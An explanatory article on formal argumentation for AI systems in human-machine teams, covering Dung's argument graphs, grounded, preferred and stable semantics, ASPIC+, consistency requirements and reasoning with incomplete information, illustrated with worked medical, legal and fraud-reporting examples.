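# Argumentation as a way for AI systems in human-machine teams to handle incomplete and inconsistent information

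## The claim that machines in human teams must be able to argue

In artificial intelligence, argumentation (also called computational or formal argumentation) is the study of how a machine can put together reasons for and against a claim, weigh them, and reach a conclusion that it can take back when better reasons turn up. The study of argument goes back to Aristotle, but the field's mathematical core dates from 1995, when the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory that treats arguments as points in a network and considers only which ones attack which. Researchers have since built prototypes for law, medicine and public consultation. Some now propose argumentation for human-machine teams, in which people and AI systems hold different information and must reach a joint decision or carry out a joint task.

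*Toward Artificial Argumentation* (Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, 2017), a review article by nine researchers in the field, makes a short case for giving machines the ability to argue. The case relies on a few terms that have narrower meanings here than in everyday speech.

### The terms

Two friends at dinner are deciding whether to take the 22:40 train home. An argument is a claim together with the reasons for it, such as "the timetable lists a 22:40, so we can stay for dessert". A counterargument gives a reason to reject another argument, such as "there are engineering works tonight, so we can't rely on the timetable". Researchers say that the counterargument attacks the first argument.

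Information is incomplete when some relevant facts are unknown, as when the friends do not know whether the works affect their line. Information is inconsistent when the available statements cannot all be true together, as when the rail company's app shows the 22:40 running and a poster at the station shows it cancelled. The friends could find a missing fact by making a phone call, but to resolve a contradiction they have to decide which source to believe, and gathering more facts may not help.

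A conclusion is defeasible when it is reasonable to draw now but may have to be withdrawn later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines the reasoning behind such conclusions as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". The philosopher John Pollock gives an example from ordinary perception, the belief that a wall is grey because it looks grey (Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*). Finding a tinted lamp in the room would be a reason to give up that belief.

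If the friends consult a phone assistant, they form a human-machine team with it. The assistant has live departure data but no record that one of them has a sprained ankle and needs twenty minutes to reach the platform, so neither side can settle the question alone. The assistant probably runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, and can therefore answer questions, hold a conversation or draft a letter.

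### The argument of 2017

Atkinson and colleagues give their reasoning in a few sentences, as an explanation of why their field is growing. In steps, it runs:

1. Information in real situations is often incomplete and inconsistent.
2. A robust intelligent system must be able to handle such information.
3. It must do so in a way that "somehow emulates" the way people do.
4. One of the key ways in which people do so is by arguing, either inwardly, by weighing arguments against counterarguments, or outwardly, in discussion and debate.
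5. So a robust intelligent system should be able to argue.

Few people would dispute step 2. Step 1 is an empirical claim, and there is a little direct evidence on it for human-machine teams. *Abstract Argumentation for Hybrid Intelligence Scenarios* (Ho, de Boer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of projects at a Dutch research centre that combines human and machine intelligence. Of the 21 projects that answered, 14 had to deal with conflicting information. In one, a scheduling assistant had a manager's 10 a.m. meeting on the calendar and a message that the manager was ill. In another, a biographical database held two death dates for the same man. Six projects had no conflicting information, and one had no formalised data to examine. Conflicting information therefore seems to arise often but not always, at least in one research programme whose members were describing their own work.

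The argument depends most on step 3, which Atkinson and colleagues state with little defence. A pocket calculator is reliable even though it doesn't do sums the way a clerk does. Likewise, a machine working alone might handle contradictory data just as well by a method no person would use.

In step 4, argument is only "one of the key ways" in which people cope. People also go and look, ask someone who knows, trust the source that was right last time, or put the decision off, and a machine could copy any of these. Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022), in *Argumentation*, go further and call argument the "means for human reasoning", drawing on experiments that the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber brought together in 2011. But in the same account people argue to defend positions they already hold, which is not obviously a habit to build into a machine. Even on this stronger version of step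 4, then, the five steps give a defeasible reason for the conclusion, not a proof.

### From a team of robots to a team with people

Atkinson and colleagues close with a long-term prospect in which robots of different kinds and abilities must survey a large burning building together. Each robot senses only its own surroundings, and they must exchange information and coordinate while the fire changes. Their combined information is therefore always incomplete and inconsistent, and they may have to revise their goals and plans at any moment. The robots might have nothing in common except the ability to argue, and argument would then be "a sort of universal social glue" for joining robots and other intelligent agents.

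Firefighters appear in this passage only as a comparison. The team is all robots, and step 3 is no stronger for them than before, since two machines could in principle exchange probabilities or raw sensor readings instead of reasons.

The version of the claim for teams that include people has a different source. In 2013 Sklar, Azhar and colleagues described, in *A Case for Argumentation to Enable Human-Robot Collaboration*, what goes wrong when a robot can only take orders and report results. Unlike a human colleague, such a robot cannot talk problems over with its partner. It can report a failure but cannot discuss the causes or what to try next. If it has information that a plan will fail, it cannot explain this before setting out. If an unexpected opportunity comes up, it cannot interrupt its task to suggest a different one, so the person's own knowledge limits what the team can attempt.

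Reed, who co-wrote the 2017 review, then made mixed teams the goal in *How AI can make us better at arguing* (2017). Reed wanted teams of arguers, "some human, some machine", rather than a machine that beats people in debate. The teams would work on problems from intelligence analysis to business management, and the software would recognise types of argument, criticise them, offer other views and probe reasons.

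Dietz and colleagues give the reason for step 3 that was missing from the robot example. They hold that machines will cooperate better with people if they argue in ways compatible with how people argue. One of their examples is an assistant that reads restaurant reviews. The user tells it to avoid expensive places but says the food should be good. A complaint about price then outweighs most points in a restaurant's favour, though not praise for the cooking. The assistant gives reasons of the same kind as the user's instruction, so the user can follow them and object to one. In a team, machines should argue as people do because their human partners have to understand what they did and be able to dispute it. Whether a machine would be more accurate if it reasoned differently from people is a separate question.

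Around 2017, according to Reed, trained analysts needed hours to analyze the arguments in a few minutes of discussion. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) point out in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* that language models can now do much of this work on ordinary text, but that the models' own reasoning is hard to inspect and verify. They propose agents that reason with people instead of for them, in which a language model writes the arguments and a separate formal program decides which ones to accept. In their medical example, the system recommends drug X because the symptoms match a condition that X treats, but the recommendation may change when the physician adds that the patient has a contraindication. Vasileiou and colleagues call this combination of language models and formal programs "essential" for trustworthy AI where the stakes are high.

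### What an arguing machine would have to do

Atkinson and colleagues sort the field's models into five layers. The boundaries between layers are not sharp, and a given system may use only some of them, but together the layers form a list of abilities.

- Build arguments (the structural layer). In the simplest logical form an argument is a pair (Φ, α), where Φ is a set of statements from the machine's knowledge base and α is a claim that follows logically from Φ. Other systems chain together defeasible rules, or use common patterns of reasoning that come with a checklist of critical questions.
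- Relate arguments to one another (the relational layer). One argument may attack another, support it, form part of it, or rank above it. An argument graph records these relations, above all the attacks.
- Exchange arguments with others (the dialogical layer). A dialogue protocol fixes which moves each participant may make. It might allow a new argument only if it attacks an earlier one, for instance.
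- Assess the arguments and draw a conclusion (the assessment layer). Atkinson and colleagues use a patient with hypertension. The arguments for diuretics and for betablockers attack each other, because giving one treatment rules out the other, and the patient's emphysema is an argument against betablockers. A semantics, which is a rule for deciding which sets of arguments can stand together, then favours diuretics.
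- Fit the arguments to the audience (the rhetorical layer). A politician who wants a tax rise may speak of investing in the nation's children.

Machines have had the most trouble with arguments in ordinary language. A program that builds its arguments from a formal knowledge base can mechanically find which ones attack which others. In a newspaper column or a conversation, finding how the arguments relate is as hard as finding the arguments themselves, and readers may reasonably disagree about the relations.

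The rhetorical layer is awkward for a different reason, which is that a teammate who picks arguments for their effect is not always a good teammate. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from the research community on autonomous agents, warn that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. Of the five abilities, rhetoric is the one a designer of a human-machine team might want to restrict.

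### Three meanings of "must"

The claim that a machine in a human team must be able to argue could mean that arguing is useful, sufficient or necessary, and each meaning would need different evidence. Authors in the field shift between these meanings. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) has "needs" in its title but only "ideally suited" in its text. Sklar and colleagues claim usefulness when they write that argumentation "can support" collaboration, as do Mirsky and colleagues when they call it "a means of turning disagreement into an inspectable process".

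Usefulness is the easiest to test. A study could give the same decisions to people working with a machine that argues and to people working with one that only recommends, then compare both groups with people and machines working alone. Vasileiou and colleagues list what to measure: whether the system saves time after counting the time people spend inspecting and correcting its arguments, whether joint decisions contain fewer errors, how easily people find and fix mistakes, and whether mental effort rises or falls. Most existing benchmarks score single tasks, such as extracting arguments from a text, so they cannot measure these effects.

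The case for argumentation also depends on what it is compared with. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) call argumentation "a most suitable paradigm" for systems that show a person the evidence for and against several hypotheses. They compare it with weight of evidence, a method that scores how strongly each item of evidence counts for or against a hypothesis. They say argumentation also lets one hypothesis affect another and lets the user contest any part of the structure. These are real differences between the formalisms, but only an experiment could show whether they help people make better decisions, and this is a position paper.

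One clear failure would show that a machine needs more than the ability to argue to cope with incomplete and inconsistent information, and possible examples are easy to find. The two friends cannot learn whether the works affect their line by arguing about the app and the poster; someone has to ring the station. Mirsky and colleagues add that formal guarantees hold only if the arguments that reach the formal program are accurate and complete. A conflict of interests may require negotiation, and dealing with a participant who lies requires a model of deception as well as a method for weighing arguments. People may also rank values differently without anyone being wrong. Dietz and colleagues make one of the larger claims for argumentation, but even they describe a logical foundation as only a first step.

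The strongest version of the claim is that argumentation is necessary, meaning that no machine without the ability to argue could do the job. Even many successful argumentation systems would do little to prove this, because a single rival method that did as well would refute it. The survey by Ho and colleagues is weak evidence against it. They could see how to apply argumentation to 10 of the 14 projects with conflicting information, but could not easily see how to apply it to the other four, which worked with data such as images, numbers and search logs or had no formal representation of their knowledge. The evidence is weak because they did this matching on paper and did not show that some other method handled those four.

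Whether machines must be able to argue also depends on what "argue" means. Leofante and colleagues want decisions to be contestable, meaning that a person can inspect and challenge the reasons, and a good challenge can change the result. In their example, a lender's rules refuse anyone without continuous employment. An applicant learns that career breaks caused the refusal and replies that the employer had encouraged the breaks for training. A contestable system must be able to consider that reply and, if it is sound, allow an exception. This exchange is an argument, whatever the software does internally. If arguing means taking part in such exchanges, contestable decisions require it almost by definition.

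Even if machines in human teams must be able to argue, they may not need an internal argument graph. A language model or a set of rules that a clerk can amend might handle the exchange without one. To show that formal argumentation is necessary, researchers would have to test systems built with and without it on the same challenges, and find that only those with it reliably change their answers when a challenge is sound and keep them when it is not.

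## Theory: drawing conclusions from contradictory information

A machine that changes its answer when someone raises a sound challenge needs a way to decide which conclusions to give up. Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, does not provide one. It fails on inconsistent information because a reasoner can derive anything from a contradiction, and on incomplete information because a reasoner can never take back a conclusion after learning more.

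### Two failures of classical logic

Let P be the statement "the 22:40 is running", which the friends read in the rail company's app. The poster at the station gives them not-P. Let Q be any other statement, such as "the station is made of cheese". A machine that stores both P and not-P can reason as follows:

1. P. (The app shows this.)
2. P or Q. (If P is true, then at least one of P and Q is true, whatever Q is.)
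3. Not-P. (The poster shows this.)
4. Q. (At least one of P and Q is true, and P is not, so Q is.)

Every step is valid, and people use the last one all the time. Someone who knows that Edith is going to Vienna or Rome, and that she is not going to Rome, concludes that she is going to Vienna. But Q can be any statement, so the machine can derive anything from a contradiction, which logicians call explosion. Even if a database has only one contradiction among a million sound entries, the machine can derive every answer to every question from it.

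Classical logic also gives no way to withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. A proof derives a conclusion from premises, and it remains a proof if someone adds another premise. The set of conclusions can therefore grow but never shrink, a property called monotonicity. *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence* (Van Eemeren et al., 2014) illustrates this with Edith's trip, in which the conclusion that she is going to Vienna stands whatever else the reasoner learns. If Edith then phones to say that she has cancelled the trip, a reasoner using classical logic must keep the conclusion that she is going, add that she is not, and can then derive any statement from the contradiction.

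Mathematicians want monotonicity, meaning that a theorem remains proven when new premises are added. This property suits everyday reasoning badly. People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety can fly, but they change their minds when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Rewriting the rule as "all birds except penguins fly" does not solve the problem, because the machine would then have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin before concluding that Tweety can fly. The programmer would also have to add exceptions for ostriches, birds with broken wings and so on. With incomplete information, the machine might never reach a conclusion.

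In a non-monotonic logic, adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Researchers proposed many such logics in the 1980s and early 1990s. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* describes arbitrating between conflicting pieces of information, which people also do when they argue, as a key concern of this research.

### Dung's argument graph

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) proposed a way to decide between conflicting arguments without considering what they are about. He starts with the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" and a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I says that A's government is blocking negotiations because it does not recognise I's government. A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either. I answers that A's government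 is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, I has the last word.

To turn this into mathematics, Dung defines an argument graph as a set of arguments together with a set of ordered pairs (A, B), each meaning that A attacks B. Three definitions say when arguments can stand together:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
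- An argument A is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument B that attacks A, some argument in S attacks B. In other words, S defends A.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.

If nothing attacks an argument, it is acceptable with respect to every set, even the empty one, because it needs no defence.

Dung then defines several semantics. An algorithm can find the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding every argument that the current set defends, until there is nothing left to add. In a finite graph this process must end, because every round except the last adds at least one argument. Formally, if F(S) is the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S, the grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S.

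These additions never create a conflict. Suppose that S is admissible and defends A. If some B in S attacked A, some C in S would attack B, which is impossible because S is conflict-free. If A attacked some B in S, some C in S would attack A, because S defends its members, and the first case rules that out. A larger set still defends everything that S defended, so the reasoner can add the arguments one at a time and the set stays admissible.

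A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but some graphs have no stable extension.

### The patient with hypertension

In the hypertension example from Atkinson and colleagues, A1 stands for the argument for diuretics, A2 for the argument for betablockers and A3 for the argument from the patient's emphysema. A1 and A2 attack each other, and A3 attacks A2. The quarrel about negotiations has the same graph, with I's opening statement as A1, A's reply as A2 and the charge of terrorism as A3, so the calculation is the same for both.

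The search for the grounded extension starts with the empty set. The first round adds A3 because nothing attacks it. The second round adds A1 because A3 attacks A2, the only argument that attacks A1. The third round adds nothing, because no argument attacks A3 and so no set can defend A2 against it. The grounded extension is {A3, A1}, so the doctor should prescribe diuretics.

Without the emphysema, A1 and A2 still attack each other, so no argument is unattacked in the first round and the grounded extension is empty. The sets {A1} and {A2} are both admissible, since each argument attacks its attacker. Neither set can be enlarged and remain admissible, so they are the two preferred extensions.

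In the final case, A3 is back, but the hospital discovers that the emphysema entry came from another patient's file. This discovery is a new argument, A4, which attacks A3 and which nothing attacks. The first round adds A4, which removes the medical objection to betablockers. But A4 doesn't settle the dispute between A1 and A2, so the second round adds nothing and the grounded extension is {A4}. The preferred extensions are {A4, A1} and {A4, A2}.

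| Arguments in the graph | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | empty | {A1} and {A2} |
| A1, A2, A3 | {A3, A1} | {A3, A1} |
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | {A4} | {A4, A1} and {A4, A2} |

In all three graphs, the preferred extensions are also stable. Between the second row and the third, the doctor loses a conclusion after gaining an argument, which cannot happen in classical logic. Betablockers also become an option again because A4 defeats the argument that had excluded them, an effect called reinstatement. The graph contains contradictory advice, but no absurd conclusions follow from it.

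The calculation does not determine which drug to prescribe, though. Given A1, A2 and A4, grounded semantics leaves the choice open and preferred semantics gives two defensible positions. A doctor who has to prescribe something today needs another basis for choosing, such as cost, side effects or the patient's wishes. If none is available, the doctor may need another test.

### Where the semantics disagree

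Dung proves that in a finite graph with no cycle of attacks, the grounded extension is also the only preferred and the only stable extension. The choice of semantics therefore matters only when arguments attack each other in a circle. A well-known example is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to think he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to think he was not. As with the two drugs, the cautious grounded semantics gives no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist, while preferred semantics gives two positions, one for each answer.

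Three arguments that attack each other in a circle are harder to handle. Van Eemeren and colleagues give an example with three Dutch football clubs. Suppose Ajax usually beats Feyenoord, Feyenoord usually beats PSV, and PSV usually beats Ajax. Each record is a reason to call the winner the best team and to reject the argument for the loser. The argument for PSV attacks the argument for Ajax, and only the argument for Feyenoord can defend it. But the argument for Ajax attacks the argument for Feyenoord, so a reasoner can't accept both. The same problem arises for the other two teams, so no admissible set contains any of the three arguments. The only preferred extension is therefore empty, and there is no stable extension.

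Before 1995, many researchers took the lack of a stable extension as a sign that the knowledge base contained a mistake. Dung disagreed and gave a counterexample about marriages. Each possible couple is an argument, and one couple attacks another if they share a person who would rather be in the first. Two of the five people love each other, and the other three form a love triangle. The graph has no stable extension because no arrangement settles the triangle, so stable semantics yields no conclusion even about the happy couple. Preferred semantics accepts the couple and leaves the triangle unresolved. The knowledge base describes these conflicting preferences correctly, and a machine that works with people will encounter many such conflicts.

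Grounded and preferred semantics can also differ on what follows from an unresolved conflict. Suppose the arguments for the two drugs both attack the argument "no suitable treatment exists, so send the patient home", which in turn attacks "the patient should start treatment today". Under preferred semantics, each of the two extensions includes starting treatment today, because the argument for one drug or the other defends it. Under grounded semantics, the reasoner accepts neither drug argument, so nothing defends starting today and the extension is empty. It seems odd to refuse a conclusion that holds whichever way the dispute goes, but that conclusion rests on two arguments that contradict each other, and both might be wrong.

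Dung left at least one puzzle open. Suppose the only attacks are by argument A, which attacks both itself and argument B. The only preferred extension is empty, because A conflicts with itself and no other argument attacks A to defend B. But one could say that A defeats itself and that B should therefore be accepted. Researchers have since defined other semantics, including CF2, which can accept sets that are not admissible.

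The graph also leaves out how strong each argument is. A retrospective written 25 years after Dung's paper gives an example where this matters. The guidelines recommend drug D1, and a recent trial favours drug D2. Some experts say the trial had too little evidence, while others say it had enough. The two recommendations attack each other, the two groups of experts attack each other, and the sceptical experts' argument attacks the case for D2. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. D1 appears in two of the three preferred extensions, but the theory does not choose an argument because it appears in more of them. If the doctor has good reason to trust the sceptical experts more and disregards the attack on their argument, the grounded extension consists of their argument and the one for D1. Atkinson and colleagues accept that judging arguments by attacks alone may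 not suit every context, and Dung also expected attacks to differ in strength.

### Building arguments and attacking them

Dung's theory starts from a finished graph of arguments and attacks, which a machine must first construct. The most widely used account of how to construct it is ASPIC+, which grew out of a European project that ran from 2004 to 2007. Modgil and Prakken (2014), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, describe ASPIC+ as a framework for specifying systems rather than a system itself. Its user supplies a formal language, a set of premises and two kinds of rule.

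A strict rule holds without exception: if Holland Park is in London and John was in Holland Park, then John was in London. A defeasible rule creates only a presumption: if a witness says something, it is usually true. Premises also come in two kinds, axioms that nobody may dispute and ordinary premises that anyone may. An argument is then one of the following:

- a single premise;
- one or more arguments joined by a strict rule that leads from their conclusions to a new one;
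- one or more arguments joined by a defeasible rule that leads from their conclusions to a new one.

The last two clauses apply to their own results, so arguments form trees with premises at the leaves and the final conclusion at the root.

Modgil and Prakken use an example to illustrate the ways to attack an argument. We believe that John was in Holland Park one morning, so we conclude that he was in London. Jan then tells us that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. If our belief about the park is just a premise, Jan's testimony attacks that premise, which is called undermining.

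We may have a reason for the belief, such as having seen John in the park while jogging. "John was in Holland Park" is then a conclusion, drawn using the defeasible rule that our senses are usually accurate. Jan's testimony attacks that conclusion by supporting an incompatible one, which is called rebutting.

Then we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park that morning and that Jan is his friend. Jan therefore has a reason to lie, and the rule about witnesses doesn't cover those with a motive to lie. Jan's testimony no longer supports the claim that John was in Amsterdam, although the motive to lie is not evidence that John was elsewhere. An attack on the inference itself is called undercutting. Pollock's tinted lamp is another example, since it removes the wall's grey look as a reason to think the wall is grey but leaves open whether it is. Once we have undercut Jan's testimony,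 our own argument stands again, by the same calculation that brought A1 into the grounded extension in the medical example.

Nobody can attack an axiom or a strict step. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must attack a premise or an earlier defeasible step.

Some researchers think arguments need to be attacked only at their premises, which is called undermining. They would make every rule strict and state hidden assumptions, such as "our senses were working normally", as premises. Modgil and Prakken reply that this approach may produce counterintuitive results, and that people jump to defeasible conclusions and then argue about them. For a machine with human partners, the second reason is probably stronger. If a doctor objects that a trial was too small to support the machine's recommendation, it helps if the machine can register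 an objection to that inference.

ASPIC+ also accounts for the strength of arguments. An attack succeeds, and is called a defeat, unless the user strictly prefers the attacked argument to its attacker. Undercutting attacks usually succeed regardless of preferences. The arguments and successful attacks form a graph, and Dung's semantics determine which arguments can be accepted. ASPIC+ does not establish which rules are true or which witness to prefer.

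### Accepting claims that cannot all be true

It might seem that a conflict-free set of arguments must have consistent conclusions. This is not so, because a program can fail to notice a conflict. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, found the problem in an early version of ASPIC that they had helped to develop. In their example, another John wears something that looks like a wedding ring and often stays out late with his friends. The program has two defeasible rules and two strict ones:

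- If someone wears such a ring, he is usually married.
- If someone often stays out late with friends, he is usually a bachelor.
- A married man always has a wife.
- A bachelor never has a wife.

The program builds an argument that John is married and extends it to conclude that he has a wife. It also builds an argument that he is a bachelor and extends it to conclude that he has no wife. The two extended arguments contradict each other, so the program records that each attacks the other. But it has no rule that "married" and "bachelor" exclude each other, so nothing attacks the two shorter arguments. Grounded semantics accepts both, so the program concludes that John is both married and a bachelor.

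The output contains no outright contradiction, since "married" and "bachelor" are just two different labels to the program. The contradiction appears when a user takes the obvious next step and asks whether John has a wife. Caminada and Amgoud therefore propose three requirements, which apply both to each extension and to the program's overall output:

- Direct consistency: the conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
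- Closure: if the conclusions lead to another statement by strict rules, the program accepts that statement too.
- Indirect consistency: even after someone applies all the strict rules to the conclusions, no contradiction appears.

The married bachelor example satisfies direct consistency but violates closure and indirect consistency. Any system that satisfies direct consistency and closure also satisfies indirect consistency. If a system violates indirect consistency, its users cannot safely reason from its answers, which would be a serious defect in a member of a team.

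Other systems of the time had the same weakness, and the obvious repair, comparing arguments in pairs, did not fully fix it. Prakken and Sartor's system, for example, checked whether strict rules would lead any two arguments to opposite conclusions. This catches the married bachelor but misses conflicts that arise only among three arguments. Suppose a tandem seats two, Carol is certainly riding it, and there are ordinary reasons to expect Bob and Eve on it as well. Any two of them could ride together, so a pairwise check finds no conflict and the program puts all three on the tandem.

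In the first part of Caminada and Amgoud's own repair, the program adds the reversed forms of each strict rule. From "a married man always has a wife" it derives "a man without a wife is not married", and it does the same for the rule about bachelors. The argument that John is a bachelor now leads to the conclusion that he has no wife and so is not married. This conclusion attacks the argument that he is married, which attacks the bachelor argument in the same way, so grounded semantics accepts only the ring and the late nights.

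This is not enough for preferred semantics. The claim that John is a bachelor can still directly attack the conclusion that he is not, and the claim that he is married can do the same to its own opposite, so the two claims can still be accepted together. The second part of the repair therefore allows a conclusion to be rebutted only if a defeasible rule produced it. "John is not a bachelor" follows from a strict rule, so the claim that he is a bachelor can no longer attack it directly. Preferred semantics then gives two sensible positions, one in which John is married and has a wife and one in which he is a bachelor and has none. Caminada and Amgoud prove that the two changes together satisfy all three requirements under grounded and preferred semantics, as long as the strict rules do not contradict one another.

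Letting the program use every valid inference of classical logic as a strict rule brings back explosion in a different form. Suppose the program has the Nixon diamond and an unrelated argument that it will rain tomorrow. It can combine "Nixon was a pacifist" with "Nixon was not a pacifist" and derive, by classical logic, that it will not rain. This new argument attacks the forecast. Grounded semantics accepts neither claim about Nixon, so nothing in the extension defends the forecast, and the program drops it. A contradiction can therefore stop the program from drawing any defeasible conclusion, even about unrelated topics. Reversing the existing strict rules adds far fewer inferences and avoids this problem.

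An argument graph does not by itself guarantee sensible conclusions. Caminada and Amgoud (2005) warn in *An Axiomatic Account of Formal Argumentation* that many straightforward ways of filling in Dung's theory give very unintuitive results. Whether a system handles contradictions well depends on its rules and on which conflicts it can detect, and a designer has to prove for each type of system that it does.

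### Earlier logics as special cases

Dung also showed that several existing logics for defeasible reasoning are forms of argumentation. The rules and facts of each logic can be turned into an argument graph, so that a statement follows in the logic exactly when it is the claim of an argument accepted under the appropriate semantics.

Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, uses rules of the form "if p holds, and it is consistent to assume j, conclude w". An example is "if Tweety is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that Tweety flies, conclude that Tweety flies". Dung translates this logic into a graph of arguments. Each argument is a pair (K, k), where K is the set of assumptions and k is the conclusion they support. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions. If the machine learns that Tweety is a penguin, it can build an argument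 with no assumptions for the conclusion that Tweety does not fly. This attacks the argument that Tweety flies, which assumes that Tweety flies. Nothing attacks the new argument in return, because it has no assumptions to contradict. Dung proves that the sets of beliefs that Reiter's logic allows correspond exactly to the stable extensions of this graph.

Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning works in levels. All arguments are in at level 0, and at each later level an argument is in if no argument that was in at the previous level attacks it. In the medical example, A1, A2 and A3 are all in at level 0, only A3 is in at level 1, and A1 and A3 are in at every later level. Pollock accepts the arguments that stay in from some level onwards. Dung shows that these are the members of the grounded extension if each argument has finitely many attackers. In other graphs, Pollock's method may accept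 fewer arguments. Dung proves similar correspondences for logic programs, which treat a statement as false if they cannot derive it.

These theorems show that a machine with an argument graph can reach any conclusion that Reiter's logic can. The translation can even improve on the original. Suppose a machine knows q, and someone adds the paradoxical rule "if it is consistent to assume not-p, conclude p". Reiter's logic then allows no set of beliefs, so the machine cannot conclude q. In the argument graph, the rule produces an argument that attacks itself, and the machine can still conclude q under preferred semantics.

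The theorems do not show that machines must use argumentation. For lack of space, Dung covered only Reiter's and Pollock's logics and logic programming. Modgil lists two more formalisms, both by Brewka, in an account of what Dung and others have proved. The theorems do not cover different kinds of approach, such as probability theory, or show that people reason by argumentation. Dung writes that nobody can formally prove the theory correct and that the only support for it is convincing examples.

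Some of Dung's examples come from economics. He shows that the stable extensions of a suitable graph match the solutions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined for games in which players form coalitions. The "arguments" here are ways of dividing the winnings. The match is impressive evidence that the theory is general, but it also suggests that the theory describes conflict in general, whether or not anyone is arguing.

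Argumentation can also be expressed as logic programming. Dung gives a logic program with two general rules that works out which arguments to accept. It accepts an argument if it is not defeated, and counts it as defeated if an accepted argument attacks it. So each formalism is a special case of the other. And a machine that applies Reiter's rules directly, without building an argument graph, reaches the same conclusions as one that builds the graph and uses stable semantics. The theorems are therefore evidence against the claim that a machine needs an argument graph to reason defeasibly.

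## Theory: reasoning while information is missing

Dung's definitions assume that the reasoner knows every argument and every attack. The friends at dinner know that the timetable lists a 22:40 and that there are engineering works tonight, but they do not know whether the works affect their line, so they cannot tell whether the second argument attacks the first. A machine in a team is often in the same position, and it has to work out whether what it does not know could change its answer.

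### Argument graphs with uncertain parts

An incomplete argument graph, which papers call an incomplete argumentation framework, marks each argument and each attack as certain or uncertain. Deciding whether each uncertain item is present produces an ordinary argument graph, called a completion. Every completion contains all the certain arguments, and it contains an attack only if both of the arguments involved are present. With n uncertain items there are at most 2^n completions. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* gives an example with two uncertain arguments and one uncertain attack, which has eight completions.

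In the friends' example, let T be the argument from the timetable and W the argument from the engineering works. It is uncertain whether W attacks T. Suppose there is also an uncertain argument R, "the rail company has postponed the works", which attacks W if it is present. These two uncertainties give four completions. The friends can accept T in three of them: in two because W does not attack T, and in the third because R defeats W. They have to give up the train only if the works affect their line and the company has not postponed them.

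Researchers say that a reasoner possibly accepts an argument if it accepts the argument in at least one completion, and necessarily accepts it if it does so in every completion. The friends accept T in three of the four completions, so they possibly but not necessarily accept it. This fraction is not a probability, because the graph contains no information on how likely the works are to affect the line.

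### Knowing when to stop asking

Suppose the friends ring the station and learn that the works are on another line. T is now acceptable in both of the remaining completions, so a second call could not change their minds. This is called stability. Mailly and Rossit (2020), in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, define an argument graph as stable with respect to an argument if the reasoner accepts the argument in every completion or in none. They suggest using stability in negotiation, for example, where a negotiator who can see that no future argument will make her preferred offer acceptable can move on to her next choice.

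Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, define stability for claims that a program derives from rules, with a fraud-reporting service of the Dutch police in mind. The program has a set of defeasible rules, a list of statements it can ask about, and a knowledge base of the answers so far. A future theory is whatever the program would have after adding any consistent set of further answers, including none. In each theory a claim has one of four statuses under grounded semantics:

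- unsatisfiable: there is no argument for the claim;
- defended: the grounded extension contains an argument for it;
- out: there are arguments for it, but the grounded extension defeats them all;
- blocked: the grounded extension contains no argument for it but does not defeat them all either.

A claim is stable if it has the same status in every future theory.

Here is a constructed example. A woman reports that she ordered a phone from a stranger online. The program has two rules:

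1. If the buyer paid and nothing arrived, it is usually fraud.
2. If the carrier is still searching for the parcel, it is usually not fraud.

The second rule takes priority over the first. Three facts are open, so there are eight completions.

| She paid | Nothing arrived | Carrier still searching | Status of "fraud" | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | defended | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | out | 1 |
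| yes | no | yes or no | unsatisfiable | 2 |
| no | yes or no | yes or no | unsatisfiable | 4 |

The program asks whether she paid, and she says no. Four completions remain, and none contains an argument for fraud, because the first rule requires a payment. The claim is stable, so the program can skip the other two questions and tell her that this is not fraud.

The answer "the carrier is still searching" has a slightly different effect. The program can no longer accept the claim of fraud, but the status could still be out or unsatisfiable, depending on the other answers. By the strict definition the claim is not yet stable. If the police only need to know whether to open a case, the program can stop here too. If they want to tell her why there is no case, it has to go on. (If the two rules were equally strong, this answer would leave the claim blocked instead of out when the other two facts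 support fraud.)

When the program only needs to decide whether to accept the claim, each of the three questions has one answer that ends the conversation. If the answers are independent and each is as likely as its opposite, the program asks an average of 1.75 questions instead of three.

In this definition, "no further information" means only that there are no further answers to the listed questions, under the present rules. Suppose the buyer mentions that the seller is her brother-in-law, who has already promised a refund. If no rule covers family or refunds, the remark does not change the program's verdict, just as the lender's rules made no allowance for an employer who had encouraged career breaks. In a team, a person can bring up a reason that the designer never thought of, so a contestable system has to be able to reopen a conclusion that was stable. *Expressivity Results for Structured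 Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) examines versions of ASPIC+ in which rules as well as facts may be uncertain, which helps with rules that a designer can foresee but not confirm.

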